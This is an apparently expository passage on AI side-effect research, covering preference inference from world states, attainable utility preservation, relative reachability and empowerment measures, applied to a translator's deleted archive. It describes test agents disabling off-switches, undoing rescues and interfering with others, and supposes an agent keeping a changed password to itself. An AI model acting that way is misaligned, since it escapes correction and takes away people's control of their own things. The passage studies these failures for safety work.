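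The algorithm describes each state of the room by a few features, such as the number of broken vases and whether Alice is standing on a carpet. It assumes that her reward, meaning how good the state is for her, is a weighted sum of these features, and it has to find the weights, θ.

For any guess at θ, a model predicts how Alice would behave. She nearly always takes the best action when it is much better than the others, but chooses almost at random when there is little between them. The algorithm then considers every past τ, a sequence of states and actions, that could have ended in the observed state s₀. Adding up their probabilities gives the likelihood of the room as the robot finds it:

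p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), the sum being over every past τ that ends in s₀.

Finally, the algorithm adjusts θ in small steps to make the observed room more likely, with a built-in assumption that extreme weights are improbable.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times, and each time could either walk round the vase or take an equally short route that would break it. Let w be how much she minds breaking it, and suppose she walks round it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). If she doesn't care (w = 0), she walks round it half the time, and the vase has about a 3 per cent chance of surviving all five crossings. If she does care (w = 3), she walks round it 95 per cent of the time, and the vase has about a 78 per cent chance. If the vase is still intact, a robot that began at even odds should now put the probability that she cares at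 about 96 per cent, compared with 66 per cent after a single crossing.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small simulated rooms. In the main tests, they told it where Alice had started.

| Test | State of the room | What the algorithm inferred | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Vase intact | Alice dislikes broken vases | Walked round the vase |
| Toy train | Train running, vase intact | She dislikes broken trains and vases, but doesn't mind where the train is | Avoided both |
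| Apples | Two apples in a basket that was empty at the start | She wants apples in the basket | Picked more apples |
| Batteries | One of two batteries gone, train still running | She wants the train to run and doesn't want batteries | Put the other battery in the train |
| Far-away vase | Vase intact, but nowhere near Alice's route | Almost nothing about vases | Broke the vase |

For comparison, they also tried a robot that avoided changing anything. It broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place. But it spared the far-away vase, and their own algorithm did not. Alice would never have walked near that vase, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it. When the researchers did not tell the algorithm where she had started, it considered routes that passed the vase, and the robot avoided the vase.

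Some of the inferences were wrong or doubtful. The algorithm gave carpets a small positive weight in the first room only because the routes to the door usually crossed them. It also couldn't distinguish wanting to get rid of batteries from wanting to keep the train running. Similarly, a reviewer who sees that the translator deleted old drafts can't tell whether the translator disliked the drafts or needed the space.

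The algorithm needs to know how the environment works. Without that knowledge, it couldn't tell whether Alice had kept the vase intact or the vase was unbreakable. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) also point out this requirement in their survey of such methods, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. In addition, Shah and colleagues chose the features by hand.

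The algorithm also has to assume how long Alice had been acting. When it assumed too long a time, it still learned what to avoid but did worse with the apples, because someone who has picked only two apples in 100 steps doesn't seem to want apples much. A reviewer could make the same mistake and conclude that a translator who had played the recordings twice in eight years didn't care much about them.

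### Simulating the past in harder cases

A program can consider every possible past only in a very small world. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) instead trains neural networks to predict which action and which earlier state led to a given state. The program works backwards from the observed state to a possible starting point. It then runs forwards from there, acting on its current estimate of the person's preferences, and compares the two runs. If it wrongly estimates that Alice prefers the vase broken, the vase breaks in the forward run but is intact in the backward run. The program therefore gives more weight to intact vases and repeats the process.

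In tests on simulated robots, the program learned to balance fairly well, judging by the videos, from a single moment in which a cheetah-like robot was balancing on its front leg. From a single moment of a jump, it learned only to hop erratically, and it needed 50 moments to match the jump fairly closely. Like the single moment of the jump, one listing of the translator's folder may be uninformative, but listings from several dates could show whether the translator was adding to the archive, tidying it or ignoring it.

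Simulating the past did not always work better than a simpler method. When the task was to run backwards, a simple rule of staying similar to one observed state scored 12,443, while the full program, which simulated the past, scored 5,730. A robot trained on the true goal scored 13,361. At balancing a pole, the full program scored 303 out of a possible 1,000 and the simple rule scored 6, but the full program's results varied widely between runs.

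Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The mess doesn't show how clean he would like the room to be. They also note that their method assumes only one person shaped a place, though usually several did. If the translator shared the disk with a colleague, the recordings might have survived because the colleague wanted them.

In both papers, the researchers used programs with known goals in place of people, so they could check their methods' inferences against those goals. A reviewer can't check inferences about the translator this way, because the reviewer doesn't already know the translator's goals.

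### What else the person could have done

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, bring these methods into a general account of how behaviour reveals preferences. They treat each piece of behaviour as a choice, even when nobody presented the person with any options. Switching off a robot, for example, is a choice between stopping it and letting it continue. An observer has to specify the set of options and a "grounding", which translates each option into what would happen if the person chose it. The probability that the person chooses option c is then

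P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), the sum being over every option c′ in the set.

Here r(c) is how good the result of c is for the person, and β is how reliably they choose what is best for them. If β is zero, they choose at random. If β is very high, their choice shows that the option they chose was at least as good as every alternative.

The state of Alice's room fits this account if the options are all the states the room could have been in and if the grounding links each state to the pasts that could have led to it. The resulting formula is close but not identical to that of Shah and colleagues.

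Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer who is wrong about unstated options may infer the wrong preferences. Suppose the translator's disk also filled up last year, and they deleted some old films but kept the archive. If they looked through the archive and chose to keep it, they preferred the recordings to 25 GB of free space. If they deleted the largest films and never thought about the archive, they made no choice about the recordings. The disk would look the same in both cases, so the reviewer should ask how the translator decided what to delete.

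### Recovery spending as a price

After a loss, a principal may pay a recovery firm, buy a replacement or spend days rebuilding files, as PocketOS did with its bookings. Jeon and colleagues do not discuss lost files, but their rule for a reliable chooser explains why such costs can help to put a price on a loss. If somebody spends c on an attempt that they think has a chance p of success, and they care only about the average outcome, then the value V of what they hope to recover satisfies

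pV ≥ c, or V ≥ c/p.

For the $600 rescue with an even chance of success, this again gives a value of at least $1,200. Suppose that attempt fails, and the translator pays another firm $450 for a 15 per cent chance. The second payment implies a value of at least $3,000, much more than the $1,050 they have spent altogether. The reviewer should therefore look at each decision separately and ask what the translator believed at the time. A total bill can also overstate the value. If the translator expected to pay $200 but unexpected charges raised the bill to $900, they never agreed to pay $900.

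These amounts are usually lower bounds on how much the owner cares, because the cost of recovery depends on the method. A translator who found the recordings in a cloud service's deleted-items folder would get them back in minutes for free, however precious they were.

How long people search can be an even poorer guide. Whittaker, Bergman and Clough (2010), in *Easy on that Trigger Dad*, asked parents to find family photographs on their computers and let them search for as long as they liked. When the parents couldn't find a photograph, they gave up after an average of 226 seconds. At $30 an hour, that is less than $2 worth of time, yet the same parents strongly agreed that one of their main reasons for taking pictures was to be able to look at them years later. Some may have planned to look again after the interview.

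The translator's refusal to pay for recovery can set an upper bound on how much the recordings were worth to them, unless they couldn't afford the attempt or doubted the firm's estimate. If nobody offered them a way to recover the recordings, we can't infer anything from the fact that they spent no money.

### When spending overstates the value

People may spend too much if they panic, which would lower β in Jeon and colleagues' formula. Suppose the recordings are worth $800 to the translator. Paying $600 for an even chance of recovery would then be a mistake, with an average loss of $200. If β is 0.02 per dollar, the translator would make this mistake about 2 per cent of the time. If panic reduces β to 0.002, they would make it about 40 per cent of the time. These values are invented, and no study shows how far a data loss lowers β. A payment that the translator approved the next morning,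 after seeing a list of missing files, is better evidence than one they approved within minutes.

A person who pays for help before knowing what is missing is trying to rescue the whole disk, much as Grigorev paid for extra support to get his entire course platform back, so the reviewer can't assign that payment to one folder. The order in which people restore files may help, but it partly reflects urgency. The translator might restore a contract first because it is due on Friday, and leave the recordings until last because no query has arrived yet.

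A legal duty can lead people to pay to recover something they have no other use for. Suppose a clinic pays $5,000 to recover old patient records because it would otherwise face a $20,000 fine. The payment shows that the clinic preferred the bill to the fine, not that anybody wanted to read the records. Losing the ability to comply with the law is still a loss, but the reviewer should not treat it as evidence that the clinic needed the records for its work.

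If an insurer or the agent's developer pays for an attempt to recover the option, the principal has little reason to refuse, even if the attempt is hopeless. The payment may reflect what the insurer owed or what the developer hoped to avoid. Only the principal's own contribution, such as an insurance excess or unpaid time, shows what they were willing to give up to recover the option.

### Photographs that nobody opens

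Spending and use both reveal little about an option that somebody wanted only as a precaution. Suppose there was a 5 per cent chance each year of a dispute in which the translator would need the recordings. The chance of six years without a dispute would be about 74 per cent, and the access log would then be empty even though the translator had good reason to keep the recordings. A reviewer who started at even odds that the recordings mattered in this way should lower that probability only to about 42 per cent after six years without use.

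Whittaker and colleagues show that people may make little use of things they value. They interviewed 18 parents who looked after their families' digital photographs. Sixteen gave keeping the pictures or seeing them in later years as a reason for photographing their children. The parents then tried to find pictures of family events, such as birthdays and holidays, from about three years earlier on average. They failed in 28 of 71 searches (39 per cent) and were obviously frustrated.

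Most of the pictures had apparently gone unopened since the parents copied them from the camera. The researchers inferred this because the folders did not show thumbnails, which parents preferred and the computer would have kept as the setting if they had opened the folders before. The parents did use the collection, and had last looked at old pictures 39 days earlier on average, but they hardly ever looked at any particular picture.

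How well parents organised their photographs was an equally misleading sign of how much they valued them. They seldom found time to sort their pictures, and those who gave folders meaningful names were no better at finding things. One mother said she organised her photographs at work because she had to, but never had time to do the same at home. A reviewer who judged value by tidiness would have concluded that she cared more about the work photographs.

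The people interviewed were professionals with young children, and they might have found it awkward to tell an interviewer that they didn't care about pictures of their children. Their frustration when they couldn't find the pictures suggests that they did care.

How easily people find old pictures also depends on the software. *It's too much for us to handle* (2023) repeated the study after smartphones had become common. Searches in computer folders now failed 71 per cent of the time, up from 43 per cent in the original study. (The 43 per cent figure is higher than 39 per cent, perhaps because it averages the parents' individual failure rates.) In phone apps, which offered a timeline, search and face recognition, only 29 per cent of searches failed. If people open what they can find, the same photographs might look neglected on a computer and well used on a phone.

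People can enjoy things they had forgotten they owned. *Rediscovery of forgotten images in domestic photo collections* (Frohlich, Wall and Kiddle, 2012) studied ten families in the south of England. Two members of one family moved a bed to make way for a new carpet and found several carrier bags of photographs. One of them "didn't even know" the photographs were there, but enjoyed looking through them. If somebody had thrown the bags away the week before, the family's behaviour would not have shown the loss. But the researchers recruited some families through a photographic society, and Kodak Research funded the project, according to the University of Surrey's *Forgotten Images*. Other families might care less about old photographs.

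### Kept by default

Keeping something doesn't show that a person values it, either. The parents estimated that they had deleted about 17 per cent of their pictures, either on the camera or while copying them to the computer. They kept the rest, often thousands of pictures, without deciding that each one was worth having. One parent still had a folder on the computer called "delete_Picture", containing pictures that somebody had apparently decided to delete.

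For *Information School academics and the value of their personal digital archives*, Cox interviewed academics who saw little value in their digital files beyond their immediate use. Their file names and lack of upkeep reflected this. The parents Whittaker and colleagues studied were also disorganised, but they cared a great deal about their pictures. A reviewer therefore could not tell from a folder name like "misc_old_2" whether its owner valued the contents.

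Organisations also accumulate files that nobody has chosen to keep. AIIM's *When Pressing Delete Is OK*, a guide to clearing out business records, says that keeping information is sometimes easier than getting rid of it, and that staff may hold on to it "just in case". But it adds that old or unopened records may still have business value, for example because an organisation has to keep some of them for a very long time.

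Files in free storage that needs no attention are like the far-away vase, because they would survive whether or not anybody cared about them. The reviewer should look for times when the translator had to choose. In the parents' study, 11 of the 18 had picked out favourites, which made up about 9 per cent of all the pictures. Picking a picture as a favourite is better evidence of its value than leaving it on the disk. The translator may have done something similar by copying three interviews into a folder for a future book.

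How the translator treats similar files after the deletion can also help show whether the lost recordings mattered. Suppose they need more space and delete another set of old interviews without listening to it, although they have no transcripts. That would be stronger evidence than years of neglect that the lost recordings didn't matter, because this time the translator had to decide whether to keep the files.

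## Why randomly chosen goals can stand in for unknown ones

If the translator never opened the recordings and can't say what they were for, the reviewer won't learn much from an interview or from past behaviour. People who design AI agents face a similar problem in advance, because they can't list everything an agent should leave alone. One method they have tried is to make up goals at random and discourage the agent from changing how well it could achieve them. Nobody needs to hold any of these goals. As Turner explains in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the hope is that an agent that remains able to pursue random goals will also remain able to pursue the correct one.

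The method is called attainable utility preservation (AUP). An agent uses it while planning, to choose its next action.

### Measuring what an agent could still achieve

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each state the agent might be in, or to each action it might take there. The agent tries to collect the highest total it can. A discount, γ, makes later rewards count for less. A reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as one now, so with γ = 0.996 a reward 100 steps away counts about two-thirds as much. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the total the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then does as well as possible.

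Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a reward function R for its task and several auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function and Q-values Qᵢ. For each possible action, the agent works out how far each Q-value would differ from its value if the agent did nothing (∅), and adds up the differences:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

This sum depends on the units of the rewards, so they divide it by the total the agent could expect on all the auxiliary goals after doing nothing:

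Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The full AUP reward is then

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose a robot could save time by knocking over a vase, and it has three auxiliary goals. Their Q-values are 10, 8 and 2 if it does nothing, and 4, 8 and 3 if it knocks the vase over. The penalty is the sum of the absolute changes, 6 + 0 + 1 = 7. Dividing this by the scale of 20 and multiplying by λ = 0.67 reduces the robot's reward for knocking over the vase by about 0.23, so it will go around the vase unless the shortcut adds more reward than that.

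Too much caution stops the agent from finishing its task. In most of the researchers' tests, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the run, after which the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The penalty then equalled the scale, leaving a reward of 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, this reward was negative, so the agent never finished.

### Why a random goal carries any information

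Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory machine that makes several kinds of widget. Breaking the machine hinders every goal that involves those widgets, which may include the owner's real goal.

The same can be true of purely random goals. Suppose a goal gives every state a random score between 0 and 1, and the agent can go to the best state within reach and stay there. If it can reach nine states, the best one scores 0.9 on average. If an action leaves only four within reach, the average falls to 0.8. Kreps's formula favours longer menus for the same reason.

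But the best random score depends mostly on how many states remain. If the agent could reach 999 states and loses 500 of them, the average best score falls only from 0.999 to 0.998, even if those 500 include the one state somebody wanted.

### Counting states instead of goals

A closely related method, relative reachability, uses states in place of goals. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, score how easily an agent can get from state x to state y. The score, reach(x, y), is 1 if the agent is already there and falls as the journey gets longer. If s is the current state and s′ is a baseline state for comparison, the penalty is

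d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max{reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0},

where |S| is the number of states. In words, it is the average loss of access across all states.

A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. But if it can't, the penalty is the same whether it has broken one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a box that an agent had to push out of its way. The agent could push the box into a corner, where it would be stuck, or sideways, where the agent could still move it. The agent could not restore the exact starting position in either case, so the simpler penalty was the same for both, and the agent took the shorter route, which left the box in the corner. With either the relative reachability or the attainable utility penalty, the agent pushed the box sideways.

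Relative reachability is a special case of AUP that uses one auxiliary goal for each state and penalizes only losses. Calculating it exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical in environments much larger than these test rooms. It also weights every state equally. Krakovna and colleagues point out that people often care about some states much more than others, and suggest learning the weights from human feedback.

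### What to compare an action with

With a starting-state baseline, the agent compares the present with the moment it began, so it gets a penalty for changes it didn't cause and may try to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant where a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry diner. With this baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to take the sushi off the belt before the diner could eat it.

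An inaction baseline, like the reviewer's no-action baseline, is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. But it can give a planning agent a bad incentive. Suppose a robot earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the robot gets a penalty as long as the vase is intact. It may therefore collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

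Turner and colleagues use a stepwise-inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot gets one penalty for moving the vase and then has no reason to put it back. But this baseline can hide harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so spilling coffee on the seats adds no penalty.

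Some effects of an action take time to appear. If an agent can still disable its off-switch on the next step, disabling it now seems to change very little. Turner and colleagues therefore have the agent predict what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing for several steps, and compare that with doing nothing throughout.

AUP also penalises gains in ability, because an agent that expects people to switch it off could achieve much more by stopping them, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage this. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such methods, adds that keeping many goals attainable discourages an agent from amassing power. Krakovna and colleagues say that penalising gains may also discourage the agent from making useful changes.

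### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of squares. Each tests for a different mistake:

- Options: pushing a crate into a corner on the way to the goal.
- Damage: bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- Correction: disabling an off-switch.
- Offset: rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back.
- Interference: stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person.

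Each trial used 30 auxiliary goals by default, each of which gave every state a random score between 0 and 1. The experiments also changed parts of the method one at a time to test which were necessary.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a model of the world | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
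| AUP with starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP with inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP penalising losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Only the full version passed every test. It had a perfect model of its world and used it to look nine steps ahead. The version without a model learned by trial and error and compared only single steps, so it missed the delayed effect of disabling the off-switch.

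Relative reachability used the inaction baseline and penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalised gains as well as losses, but they didn't run that version. The table is therefore better evidence about baselines and penalties than about whether random goals work better than states.

In Options, five random goals were enough to protect the crate. Turner and colleagues reasoned that if the ability to achieve one goal had little to do with the ability to achieve another, they would have needed an enormous number of goals to find one that protected it. That is reasonable for a room with one crate, but it doesn't show how many goals it would take to protect a disk full of unrelated files.

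### One goal in a larger world

Those rooms had dozens of possible states and one side effect each. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned rewards for building or removing certain cells. The researchers measured side effects by how far patterns of green cells, which were unrelated to the reward, ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

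The agent had a single auxiliary goal. It was built by first having the agent move at random for 100,000 steps, then training a neural network to compress what the agent had seen into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. Nobody designed the goal to protect green cells, but it was not purely random, because the network had learned it from the game.

The table compares AUP with an agent trained by the same standard algorithm without a penalty.

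| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build cells, easy version | Higher by the end of training | 27.8% of the other agent's |
| Remove cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build cells among more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Build cells while others appear at random | 111% of the other agent's | 39% |

The size of the benefit depended on the levels. In another set of runs on the easy building task, AUP earned 98 per cent of the other agent's reward but caused just over half the side effects that agent did, compared with 27.8 per cent in the earlier runs.

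A cruder penalty for any change from the starting state led to fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks. But it also reduced the reward, and in the last task the agent usually earned none.

When Turner and colleagues replaced the trained network with a plain random formula, the results were mostly worse. The formula made no difference to side effects in the removal task, though it cut them by 48 per cent in the last task. Using four or eight auxiliary goals also worked less well than using one, which surprised the researchers because extra goals had helped in the gridworlds. They suggested this might be because there are better ways to interpret the learned Q-values.

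This is early evidence from small simulated worlds. The researchers tested the agents on their training levels and counted only damage to green cells. The results suggest that a randomly chosen goal can sometimes protect something valuable, but not that one such goal would be enough to protect a translator's archive.

### Goals as tasks that somebody may ask for later

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that side effects matter because somebody may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. A broken vase rules out any later task that involves putting flowers in it. In its simplest form, their method gives the agent an extra reward in each state s:

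r(s) = β D(s) Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s).

F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and Vᵢ(s) is the best expected score on that task starting from s. β sets how much future tasks count, and D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise. Every state was treated as equally likely to be the next goal.

In the sushi restaurant, this agent took the food away from the diner, because a future task might involve the food. The researchers therefore gave credit for a future task only to the extent that it would also have been possible if the agent had done nothing from the start. In a world without chance events, the score for each task becomes

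Vᵢ(s, s′) = min{Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′)},

where s′ is the state that doing nothing would have led to. This gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

An exact version of the method avoided both side effects and interference in every test the computer could handle. A neural-network approximation was less reliable. It interfered with the sushi an average of 0.05 times per run with the baseline and 0.64 times without it. In a puzzle with three boxes, where the exact version ran out of memory, the approximation caused 1.04 side effects per run, compared with three for an agent that had no extra reward.

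Krakovna and colleagues recommend the inaction baseline that Turner and colleagues had rejected, which compares the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. In their example, an agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. A stepwise baseline penalises the agent for opening the door, but once the door is open, the agent has no reason to close it, because the vase would break if the agent did nothing. An inaction baseline still compares the broken vase with an intact one, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

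Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both undo the effect of an earlier action. People want the agent to close the door but not to put the vase back, because saving the vase was the task and letting the wind in was an accident, but neither baseline distinguishes between the two cases.

### When the true goal arrives later

The gridworld and SafeLife experiments had shown that AUP could work, but researchers had not said exactly what problem it solved. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) describes an agent that starts work without knowing its true goal. A person reveals the goal at some later step t, and until then the agent can't learn anything more about it. D is a probability distribution over the possible goals.

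They prove that the value of a plan has two parts. Apart from a constant factor, it is

E[ Σ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ) + γᵗ V_D(sₜ) ], the sum being over the steps i before t.

R̄(s) is the average reward for being in state s across all the goals in D. V_D(s) is the average, across the same goals, of the best total the agent could get from s onwards. E averages over when the person might reveal the goal and where the plan might have taken the agent by then. (They state the theorem with a rescaled form of V_D, which they call POWER.)

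Until the agent learns its goal at step t, it has to act the same way whatever the goal is, so it can expect only the average reward across the possible goals. From step t on, it can pursue the known goal as well as its position allows. The best plan therefore balances expected reward before step t against the ability to pursue whichever goal turns out to be the true one.

If there is a fixed chance p at every step that the person reveals the goal, the agent should act as if each state were worth

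(1 − p) R̄(s) + p V_D(s),

with a discount of (1 − p)γ. The more likely the person is to speak soon, the more the agent should care about keeping goals attainable. If the person is never going to speak, it should simply maximise the average reward. Krakovna and colleagues' future-task method is roughly a special case of this result in which every state is equally likely to be the goal.

Turner and colleagues found a solution that looks similar to the AUP reward, but they did not derive AUP itself, so the theorem doesn't prove that AUP is the best way to plan. They describe the choice of baseline as still "more of an art than a science".

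### Which goals to sample

The average V_D is relevant only if D resembles the real uncertainty about the goal. The theorem doesn't justify averaging over goals just because they are easy to generate.

Suppose an agent has to delete either the translator's 100 recordings or the 900 drafts. A designer might create one auxiliary goal for each file, to be able to open it later. Deleting the drafts would then make 90 per cent of the goals impossible, and deleting the recordings only 10 per cent, so the agent would delete the recordings. That is the wrong choice if nine out of ten things the translator might really ask for need a recording. Goals can be sampled at random from the list of files or from these possible requests, but only the requests reflect what the translator might want. A reviewer who scores a past deletion against sampled goals also has to choose which distribution to sample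 from.

A distribution can also be too narrow. If it contained only uses the translator had already mentioned, it would give no weight to unnamed options, which are the reason for sampling goals. A reasonable distribution would put most of its weight on the kinds of things translators do with interviews and keep some for uses nobody has thought of. Turner and colleagues accept that D is hard to specify in practice. They think existing methods may still work reasonably well when D is uncertain, but call for more theory.

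### Testing on goals the agent had not seen

Turner and colleagues also tested whether protecting one set of random goals protects others. They trained an AUP agent with 20 auxiliary goals and an ordinary agent with none, and let each act for ten steps in Options and Damage. They then revealed a new random goal and calculated the best total each agent could still reach, including what it had already earned on that goal. They repeated this with 1,000 such goals.

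In Options, the AUP agent did better on 780 of the 1,000 goals, with an average lead of 15.59. In Damage, it did better on only 493. Its average lead there was 1.22 and its median lead was −0.03, so the two agents did about equally well on a typical goal. The researchers didn't know why Damage was different.

The next test used a goal written by hand, which rewarded the agent for reaching its destination and penalised it for the side effect. The AUP agent led by 472 in Options and 495 in Damage. On the exact opposite goal, it trailed by only 2 in Options and 20 in Damage. An agent that leaves a crate in the open can still push it into the corner if somebody turns out to want that, but it can't get the crate out again afterwards.

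In Damage, bumping into the person made an enormous difference to a goal that took the person into account, but hardly any to the average random goal. A reviewer who looked only at the random goals might therefore have concluded that almost nothing had happened. The AUP agent still avoided the person, so random goals can steer an agent away from harm even when they badly understate how much the harm matters.

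### Whose abilities the method protects

Researchers have since adapted the idea. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), a theoretical paper, gives an agent that people can correct several goals, including a similar penalty based on the agent's beliefs about the world. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replaced the Q-values with scores from other models or simple checks, so that the penalty could restrain language-model agents.

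These adaptations don't settle whose options should count. As *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. Suppose an agent changes the password to the translator's archive and keeps the new one to itself. The agent can still open every recording, so its attainable utility may hardly change, but the translator can't open any of them. Conversely, if the agent loses access to a folder that the translator can still open, its penalty may be large although the translator has lost nothing. A calculation of a principal's loss has to start from what the principal could do with their own passwords, software, skills and time.

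## Scoring a past action against sampled goals

Before the agent chooses, AUP compares a possible action with doing nothing. A reviewer can make the same comparison after an action has happened, by estimating how well the translator could carry out a range of sampled tasks with and without that action. The translator doesn't need to remember the recordings or have had any plans for them.

### The procedure

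1. Rebuild both states: what the translator has now, and what they would have had if the agent had done nothing.
2. Choose whose ability to measure.
3. Draw n tasks at random from a stated distribution of goals.
4. For each task i, estimate the best score the person could reach without the deletion, Aᵢ, and after it, Bᵢ. The score can be the chance of completing the task within a week.
5. Average the losses, counting any gain as zero: L = (1/n) Σ max{Aᵢ − Bᵢ, 0}.
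6. Report the uncertainty. The standard error, s/√n, is roughly how much the average would vary if the reviewer drew a different set of tasks. Here s is the standard deviation of the losses.

The fourth step is the hardest. Turner and colleagues scored their gridworld agents on 1,000 random goals, and they could calculate the best attainable totals exactly because the rooms were tiny. They describe SafeLife as far too large for exact calculation, and a translator's working life is even larger.

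The reviewer will therefore need trials or expert judgement. The translator, or somebody with similar skills, can attempt a task on a copy of the current disk. But if no copy of the recordings survives, nobody can attempt it with the recordings in place, and the reviewer is left with two untested options. The first is to substitute interviews of similar length and sound quality from another project. The second is to ask two people who know the work to estimate the chance of success, one with the recordings and one without them, and to tell neither person about the other case.

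### Whose ability to measure

AUP measures what the agent can still do. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) tested also rewarding an agent for what others could do. In one simulation, two agents each had to make a box in a factory that had only one key. When the first agent ignored the other's reward, it left without returning the key and scored −24. The other agent couldn't get into the factory and scored −123. When the first agent gave even a small weight to the other's reward, it took one more step to return the key, and the scores were −25 and −33.

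The first agent's own score was slightly higher when it kept the key. The size of the other agent's loss depends on penalties the researchers chose, so it doesn't indicate how large real losses would be. But the example shows that a reviewer who measures the wrong party's abilities can miss a loss completely.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes measuring how likely a person would be to attain each of many possible goals if they pursued it. The measure uses a model of how people actually behave, including their mistakes and what they don't know. For example, if a forensic expert could piece the recordings together from fragments on the disk but the translator couldn't, the fragments would hardly raise the translator's score unless the translator could find and afford an expert.

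An older measure, empowerment, ignores goals and measures, in bits, how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example of how misleading this can be. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One robot lets the person flip any of seven switches unrelated to the goals but blocks every route to them. The person then has 9 bits of empowerment but can attain none of the goals. If another robot freezes the switches and leaves the routes open, the person can attain any of the four goals but has only 3.7 bits. By the same measure, deleting the archive might look like a gain, because the translator can fill 40 GB of free space in an enormous number of ways.

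Other people may also have lost something. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) compares how much influence bystanders have over future states when an assistant is helping someone else and when there is no assistant. The no-assistant case is close to the reviewer's no-action baseline, but the paper measures influence rather than goals, so its method could have the same problem as the switches. For a shared archive, the reviewer can repeat the procedure for each person affected. The students at DataTalks.Club, for instance, would need a different list of tasks from Grigorev's.

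### The archive and five tasks

Suppose the reviewer samples five tasks and estimates the translator's chance of completing each one. All the numbers are invented.

| Task | Without the deletion | After the deletion | Reason for any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the current chapter | 0.9 | 0.9 | |
| Check a quotation against the speaker's words | 0.8 | 0.2 | Only some interviews have transcripts |
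| Edit a long video for a client | 0.6 | 0.7 | The disk has more free space |
| Show an editor how a disputed passage changed | 0.7 | 0.5 | Some drafts are gone |
| Write a grant application | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Total | 3.5 | 2.8 | |

The scores changed by 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 0.9. Dividing by the total without the deletion, as AUP does, gives 0.9/3.5, or about 0.26. Counting only the decreases gives 0.8/3.5, or about 0.23.

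The second figure is the better measure of what the translator lost, because AUP counts gains for a reason that applies to agents, not to a translator with more disk space. The reviewer can list the gain separately, since it is relevant to whether the agent did a good job overall.

The mean loss per task is 0.8/5, or 0.16, with a standard error of about 0.12. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from below zero to 0.48, so five tasks are far too few. If other tasks varied as much as these, the reviewer would need about 75 of them to bring the standard error down to 0.03. The reviewer should also report the individual scores, because the mean does not show how uneven the losses are. Three of the five tasks lost nothing, so the median loss is zero, while one task became nearly impossible.

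The standard error reflects only chance variation in which tasks were sampled, not errors in the scores. For example, if more transcripts survive than the reviewer thought, so the chance of checking a quotation is 0.5 rather than 0.2, the mean loss falls from 0.16 to 0.10.

Heitzig and Potham would combine the scores differently. In the version they favour, leaving out their discount for delay, the reviewer squares each score, adds the squares and takes the logarithm to base 2. The sum falls from 2.55 to 1.84, so the translator's power falls from 1.35 bits to 0.88. Someone certain to attain any one of k goals they chose would have log₂ k bits, so this is like going from about two and a half guaranteed goals to fewer than two. Squaring gives extra weight to goals a person can reliably attain, which suits a translator who would rather be sure of checking one quotation than have a slim chance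 of checking several.

### No known test on language-model agents

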